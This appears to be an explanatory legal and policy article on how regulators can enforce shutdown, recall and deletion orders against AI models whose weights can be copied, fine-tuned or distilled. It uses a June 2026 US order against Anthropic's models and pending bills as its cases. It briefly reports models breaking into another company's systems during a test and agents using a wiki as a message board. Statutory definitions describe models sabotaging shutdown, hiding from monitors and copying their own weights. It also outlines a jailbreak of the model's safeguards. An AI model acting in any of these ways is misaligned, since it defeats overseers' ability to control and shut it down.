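# Enforcing shutdown and restriction orders on AI systems that can be copied or redeployed

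## What can a regulator order, and how can an AI system escape the order?

Governments have long had powers to stop dangerous activities by grounding aircraft, suspending permits and closing factories. In recent years they have begun to use similar powers on artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator may order a company to switch off an AI service, keep certain people from using it, take it off the market or destroy the software behind it. These restriction orders face a difficulty that orders against aircraft and factories do not, because the core of an AI system is a computer file, and whoever holds the file can copy it, alter it, move it abroad or sell it.

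### The file and what people do with it

Modern AI systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the network gives useful output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

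Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it takes only a few. Nearly all the expense is in making the weights, so someone who gets them from another person avoids it.

The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer chooses, and customers send in requests and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines. The model is only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A person who takes only the weights gets the model's abilities without those filters.

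Fine-tuning and distillation also matter for enforcement. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It produces a variant, which has somewhat different weights but mostly the same abilities. Distillation trains a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher", which transfers abilities without copying weights. It can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, and notes that distillation also works on closed models.

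### How cheap copying is

The size of the file follows from the number of weights, or parameters, and the number of bits that each one occupies. For a model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 4,000,000,000,000 bits = 500 gigabytes (GB)

The transfer takes about 67 minutes over a 1 gigabit per second connection and about 7 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

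Real files come close to this. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reports a 594 GB download for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a trillion parameters at 4 bits. That would take about 79 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. The previous version took up 1.03 terabytes (TB), and Willison attributes the saving to the coarser 4-bit numbers. A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would transfer in roughly three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second or 21 minutes at 10, so models are not growing fast enough to make them difficult to move.

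The recipient of a copy also doesn't need a data centre. A developer quoted by Willison ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. That speed would suit one patient user, but a business with thousands of customers would need many more machines. A private copy is therefore much easier to keep running than a public service.

Even a developer that has never shared its model has more than one copy of it. Barnett points out that frontier training spreads many instances of the weights over different hardware and saves checkpoints. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

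### Cars, aircraft and factories

Older stopping powers were developed for things that are scarce and have a physical location. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the Boeing 737 MAX and closed American airspace to it. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts running systems, that the order took effect at once and allowed only aircraft already in the air to continue to their "soonest planned landing". The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. An airline cannot duplicate a grounded jet overnight or fly one in secret for long. Orders to stop a factory are even easier to enforce. European law on major industrial hazards requires governments to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously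 deficient, and an inspector can visit the plant to check that it has stopped.

A recall can work on software if the maker can still reach every copy. When the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla fixed them with an over-the-air update, and the cars stayed on the road. This was possible because Tesla could still send updates to each car and owners could not copy the cars. The developer of a closed model can also change it for all users at once, because every request passes through servers the developer controls. It can no longer do this for any copy that leaves those servers.

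### What the orders aim at

Every legal order binds a person or a company, because only they can obey it or be punished. Orders differ in what they require that person or company to act on.

An order to suspend access requires the company to stop answering requests, but the weights may stay where they are. An order to restrict users or uses is nominally narrower but can have the same effect. In June 2026, for example, the US government told the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports legal commentators' view that export controls had never before applied to access to a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

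A restriction on use can also cover a capability, whichever model supplies it. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an order that barred it from using any facial recognition system in its shops and online retail platforms for five years, so changing suppliers would not have got it around the ban.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers (the organisations using them) already have, and means getting these back, taking them out of service or disabling their use. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (the company legally responsible for putting it on the market) restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

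A deletion order requires a company to delete the model file itself. The US Federal Trade Commission issued one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent. Perez explains that an order to destroy only the photographs would have let Everalbum keep the models it had collected them to build, so the Commission ordered the company to delete the models as well.

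The last target is infrastructure, meaning the hosts, search engines, app stores and payment firms that a service depends on. A few such intermediaries control access for many others. The European Court of Justice relied on this in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, when it required the search engine to drop certain links from searches on a person's name but left the newspaper page in place. An order to one company then limits access to material on many sites, though the material remains.

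### Firm A and model M

Suppose Firm A sells access to a closed model, M, and has also licensed a bank to run M on the bank's own servers. A regulator finds M dangerous and orders Firm A to stop offering it. Firm A might relaunch M under another name. The same people might set up Firm B, which buys the weights. The bank might fine-tune its copy and keep using the result. A copy of M might also appear on a public download site. The table shows how each kind of order applies to these cases, assuming that an order binds only the party it is addressed to.

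| Order and its target | Firm A renames M | Firm B buys the weights | The bank fine-tunes its copy | A copy appears on a public site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access (service) | Escapes if the order identifies M only by name | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Ban a use (capability) | Caught | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Withdraw from sale (supply) | Escapes if the order identifies M only by name | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
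| Recall (copies with customers) | Old copies caught, new sales escape | Escapes | Caught only if Firm A can disable the copy or the bank cooperates | Escapes |
| Delete (file) | Caught if Firm A deletes every copy | Escapes if the sale came first | Escapes | Escapes |
| Block M at a host (infrastructure) | Caught if the host recognises M | Caught while Firm B uses that host | Escapes | Caught on that host only |

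Renaming is the weakest of the four moves because Firm A still exists and the regulator can order it to stop again. Firm A gains time and an argument about wording, and American courts have taken such arguments seriously. In 2010 a court blocked a six-month government moratorium on deepwater oil drilling. The Department of the Interior withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. The trial judge treated this as contempt, but the appeal court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. In that case a government department avoided a court order, but the reasoning doesn't seem limited to governments. The question is still unsettled. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide, in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games, whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't address its conduct.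 A regulator can avoid the argument by identifying M by its weights or abilities instead of its product name.

The sale to Firm B does more damage, because it puts the model in the hands of a firm that the order doesn't bind. (In other industries, a new firm that carries on a sanctioned firm's business is called a phoenix company.) Even a deletion order may achieve little. The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders both relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had made the required deletions. If Firm A sold the weights in May and received its order in June, it could erase its own copies, truthfully swear that it had done so, and leave M running at Firm B. Acting quickly might help the regulator. Barnett accepts that authorities might stop further spread while only a limited group holds the weights, but expects it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody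 had copied them again.

Whether an order reaches the bank's variant depends largely on where the fine-tuning happened. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. The variant then stays on the developer's servers and goes offline when the regulator suspends the service. The bank in the example has the file, so suspension and withdrawal do not affect its copy, as Firm A is no longer supplying anything. Recall is meant for this situation, and it works if Firm A built in a way to disable the copy or if the bank gives it up.

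Fine-tuning adds a second obstacle because it changes the file, so a search for exact copies of M will no longer find the bank's version. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, American platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and they must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". A rule for models with the same wording would miss the bank's version after one round of training. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

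Once a copy is on a public site, the regulator no longer knows who to send an order to. It can still order hosting sites to remove the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still get a copy from somebody who saved or reposted it. Other companies may also start offering the model almost immediately. When Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights in July 2026, Willison found seven providers selling access to it through one marketplace, OpenRouter. Moonshot released that model deliberately, and its licence requires model-hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Companies of that size are probably also the ones a regulator could reach. For a closed model like M, the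 public copy would have to come from a leak or a theft, and as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

Distillation can evade an order without anyone copying the model. If Firm B had collected M's answers while the service was running and trained its own model on them, an order about M's weights would not cover Firm B's model. Only an order against the capability itself would, and it would have to bind Firm B too. Such orders are blunt. Rite Aid lost the use of every facial recognition system for five years, including any that worked well, and a regulator who banned a capability across a whole market would stop many companies that had no connection to M.

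## What happened when the United States ordered two AI models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By the night of 12 June, it had switched both off for every customer because the US Department of Commerce had forbidden it to give foreigners access without a licence. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

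Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

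### From the first phone call to the shutdown

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak that its researchers had found in Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that a government caller gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m., to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". The models stayed up after the deadline passed.

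The formal order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person here is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's engineers.

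Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to distinguish American users from foreign ones in real time. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic alone, but many customers used the models through other companies, so Anthropic had to deal with that access too. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, Amazon's cloud division told customers that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026), which offered Fable inside its Copilot coding assistant, suspended the model the same day and cited Anthropic's announcement.

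### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House "AI czar", gave the fullest account from the government's side. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" imposed the control after Amodei refused. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. A senior official told Politico that the government turned to the controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, a remark repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

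Officials may have had a second motive. An unnamed source cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said they suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter did cite a related risk, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy seen by Reuters and described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

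Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its 12 June statement, it described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. The company's later post added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

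Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

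Anthropic was describing what this jailbreak had produced, but officials seem to have worried more about what a better one might produce, given the model behind the filters. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On that view, whether Fable's safeguards would have held against a determined attacker matters more than whether weaker models can do the same task. The later evidence on the safeguards favours Anthropic. The company reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

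### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control what American companies send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A new rule normally requires public notice and comment. BIS can avoid that delay by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

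Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 Act, permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

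Neither fits the order neatly. The first concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. The second comes with conditions, and the Commerce Department had never used it, according to an export control expert cited by Dawn. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, asks whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as section 4817 requires.

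Even if both provisions apply, something still has to be exported. Sending the weights to a server in another country would probably count. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If the weights are controlled technology, letting a foreign engineer handle them at Anthropic's offices could be a deemed export. Customers are in a different position because they never see the weights.

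Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The essay also notes that the regulations leave object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, out of the deemed export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The House had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power.

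The government could argue that a foreign laboratory could distil the model, so access could eventually amount to a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that laborious extraction is also possible with object code, which the regulations still exempt. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein discusses, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This second argument seems stronger, but it supports a control on certain answers, and the letter restricted whole models. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would have had to show that Fable's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and whether they could is part of the disagreement about the jailbreak.

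Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the order. Legion relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued. The complaint argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

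*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, records that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. The case left open whether access to a model is an export. Doubts about the order's legality did not slow compliance, and the order ended before a court could resolve them. A regulator who needed a ban to last for years could not count on avoiding a court ruling.

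### What Anthropic gave in return

The restrictions came off in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could check a short list of users but not the general public.

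The 30 June letter lifted the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic's own post is more specific. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that this would also interrupt more harmless coding work. It then listed four commitments to the government, some of which continued work already under way:

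- Government partners would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It would set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
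- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could have given the two sides a common measure of severity in their June dispute.

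Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored access through its own services first and promised to restore it on outside cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working again on Amazon's service the same day.

The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Five senators raised similar questions with the administration in August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They also noted that OpenAI had limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after discussions with the administration. An informal request may have been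 enough to get companies to limit access once they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Why one letter was enough

Friday's informal requests failed and the letter succeeded within hours, so the binding order with penalties made a difference. But Anthropic was also especially easy to compel. Everyone knew who ran the models and where to find them. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a great deal to lose from defying the government. It called the order a mistake but announced in the same statement that it would comply. Most importantly, the models were closed, so Anthropic could shut down every public route to them, either on its own systems or by asking a partner such as Amazon.

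The order was also relatively limited. It stopped access but did not require Anthropic to erase the weights, so the same models could return in July, and nobody had to prove that every copy was gone.

The order affected far more people than it was aimed at. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while it was evaluating the models. Limiting the shutdown would have required a working nationality check, which Anthropic could not build in an evening. The senators feared that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, although that reflects what investors expected and doesn't show that customers switched.

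This case involved none of the escape routes open to Firm A. Anthropic did not sell the weights, move them to another company or relaunch the model under a new name, and the dispute did not involve a leaked copy. The letter identified its targets as the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which might have left room to argue about whether it covered a modified version. If a China-linked group had been collecting Mythos's answers, as officials reportedly suspected, the shutdown would have stopped the collection, but any model the group had already trained on those answers would have kept running.

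## Do current laws and bills reach copies and variants?

Current laws and bills cover some copies and variants. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, lets the European Commission have a model recalled, but a measure against one provider doesn't affect copies that other people hold. The United States has no comparable law yet, only bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to very large companies, so a new firm that bought a banned model would probably escape it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would extend an order to buyers and to altered versions of the model, though it also has gaps.

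### Recall under the EU AI Act

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four articles involved:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have outsiders do so, and demand access for that purpose.
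- Article 93 lets it require a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before ordering a recall, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already talking to it informally. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. On 11 September a journalist asked about recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that in extreme cases the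 Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. Regnier did not announce an order.

It is unclear what recalling a model would involve. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (roughly, finished products such as chatbots), but Article 93 applies the same words to models. Even if the definitions also apply to models, recalling a closed model would add nothing to withdrawing it for most customers, because they have no copy to return.

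The bank has a copy, but the Commission would address the recall to Firm A. Unless Firm A can disable that copy remotely, it has to rely on its contract with the bank, and returning the file achieves little if the bank keeps a duplicate. The Commission could act against the bank directly if the bank also counted as a provider, which can happen when a business modifies a model heavily enough.

Firm B would be easier to reach than the bank. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They also apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up would be within scope as soon as it began selling access to M in Europe. The Commission would still have to open a new case, because the measure against Firm A would not transfer to Firm B with the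 weights, but it could presumably reuse its evaluation of M.

The fines are less of a threat to Firm B. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million only when a company's turnover is above €500 million, so a new firm with no turnover would risk €15 million at most. That could ruin a small company, but investors who expected to earn much more from M might accept the risk.

The Commission's power to request information may be its most useful one for finding copies. A provider can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, as well as for refusing access to a model. If the Commission asked Firm A for a list of everyone who had received M's weights, Firm A would therefore have a strong reason to answer honestly. The first requests do not seem to have asked for such lists, but nothing in Cornelißen's description of Article 91 rules that out.

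It is also unclear whether the powers cover a model that its developer uses only internally. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act. If so, the Commission could evaluate them and require safeguards. But withdrawal and recall both assume that someone has supplied the model to someone else. Firm A could perhaps withdraw M from sale but keep running it for its own staff.

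### The AI Kill Switch Act and the size of the company

In the United States, the June order against Anthropic persuaded some members of Congress that the government needed a law specifically for shutting down AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

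The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or escaping its developer's control. They also include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

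A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. These checks would be stricter than those in the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders, which relied on a sworn statement. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but its request to the department would not pause the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

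Firm A would find this hard to resist, but the bill covers few companies. It applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. For a company at that minimum, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a full year's revenue from the system.

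The table applies these tests to different holders of M, assuming that M is expensive enough to qualify and that Firm A earned well over $500 million from it last year.

| Who holds M | Offers it to others? | $500 million from it last year? | Does the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm B, owned by Firm A's owners | Yes | Yes, counting Firm A's revenue | Probably |
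| Firm B, an independent buyer | Yes | No | No |
| The bank, using M internally | No | No | No |
| A volunteer download site | Yes, free of charge | No | No |

The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives an independent buyer a grace period. Suppose Firm B bought M in May 2027 and earned $600 million from it by December. The bill would begin to apply to Firm B on 1 January 2028. If its revenue were instead $400 million a year, the bill would never apply.

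The affiliate rule deals with the simplest form of evasion. It counts companies under common control together, so Firm A's owners could not escape by setting up Firm B and starting again from zero revenue. The outcome is less clear if they dissolve Firm A before Firm B opens, because the bill does not specify whether a company that no longer exists can still be an affiliate.

Homeland Security could fix some of this. The bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department must consider, among other factors, how companies make model weights available, so it could write a rule that covered anyone who acquired the weights of a model already under an order. But it could not remove the exemption for those who operate or supply a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, because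 the bill puts that exemption outside the department's rulemaking power. A volunteer site that distributed M to hobbyists would therefore stay exempt. If businesses were also downloading M there, the site might lose the exemption, but the revenue test would still exclude it unless the department had changed that test too.

The duty to preserve the weights makes sense because investigators need them to find out what went wrong. But the bill does not expressly forbid the company from selling another copy. The department might be able to add such a ban, because the bill lets it order any "proportionate" action and the listed actions are only examples.

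The bill's effect on the bank depends on how the department reads the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which requires Firm A to be able to stop inference of its own covered technology. The wording seems to allow two readings. If M still counts as Firm A's technology when it runs on the bank's servers, Firm A would have to keep a way to disable it remotely, and could hardly publish the weights at all. If the duty covers only systems that Firm A runs, it does not apply to the bank's copy. The broad reading would make orders much easier to enforce, but it would also come close to banning large companies from releasing open-weight models, and Congress would probably want to decide that explicitly.

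Loss of control is one of the emergencies in the bill, and its definition includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If the model then copied itself to a server elsewhere, the department could order the developer to shut it down, but the developer could switch off only the copies it still controlled.

The bill also might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident its sponsors cite. It excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and other structured testing, and OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The sponsors could answer that a test is no longer structured once the model has broken out of it and attacked another company. That seems the better reading, but a company facing a shutdown would contest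 it.

The idea has support beyond the two sponsors. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act deals with buyers and variants

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives the same month. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means that the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crime without human oversight, or loss of control.

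The July text has two provisions that the Kill Switch Act lacks. The first lists who an order binds: the developer, its affiliates, the "successors and assigns" of either, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts with them in the restricted activity. (An assign is someone who has received property or rights from another person.) The second lists which models an order covers. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against M also covers any model made by changing M's weights. The bill names fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantization (storing them as coarser numbers). It also covers later models trained in substantial part on M's outputs.

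Under these provisions, renaming or lightly retraining M would not help Firm A. Firm B is probably covered too, as an "assign", because it bought the weights. It could argue, however, that the word means someone who takes over the developer's business, not someone who buys a single file. Each day of violation could cost Firm B up to $10 million, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

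An order must still reach both the model and the person who holds it. The bank's fine-tuned version of M is clearly covered, whether the bank made it before or after the order. But the bank is a licensed customer, not an affiliate or a successor, and it is doubtful whether a licence makes it an assign. If it runs the model without help from Firm A, it may not be acting together with anyone. The order therefore might not bind the bank, even though the bank has a prohibited model. The same applies to a stranger who downloads a leaked copy.

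The bill covers a distilled model, meaning one trained on M's outputs, only if its development came after Firm A received the order. If Firm B collected M's answers in April and finished training its own model in May, and the order arrived in June, the order would not cover Firm B's model. The Secretary could try to name that model in a separate order, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that required more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and distillation can need far fewer. The cut-off date protects companies that lawfully trained on M's outputs, of which there may be many, from having their products banned overnight because of a danger discovered in another company's model.

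The rule about people who act together applies only to those with "actual notice" of the order, so secrecy could weaken it. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, and would have to publish only the final order, if one followed. In those first weeks, a cloud company or a buyer might not know that an order existed. The Secretary could solve this by notifying likely hosts and buyers directly, if someone had already listed them.

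The case is harder if Firm A sells M before the danger appears. The Secretary's power concerns a frontier developer's use of a model, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model. If Firm A sold M and stopped using it, and Firm B then ran it recklessly, the risk would come from a company that had never trained a frontier model, so the Secretary would have difficulty issuing an order. Firm B might be easier to reach if it fine-tuned M, because the bill counts the computing power from the original training together with later modifications. Firm B would then arguably have trained a frontier model, even if it had paid for only a small part of the training.

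The orders are also temporary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding of risk. If a full provisional order comes first, the two together last 135 days before the first renewal. The time limit protects companies from a ban that continues after the reasons for it are gone. For a model that people have already copied, the government would have to keep renewing the order, with a new finding each time, for as long as the copies remain dangerous. Somebody with a hidden copy could wait for the order to lapse.

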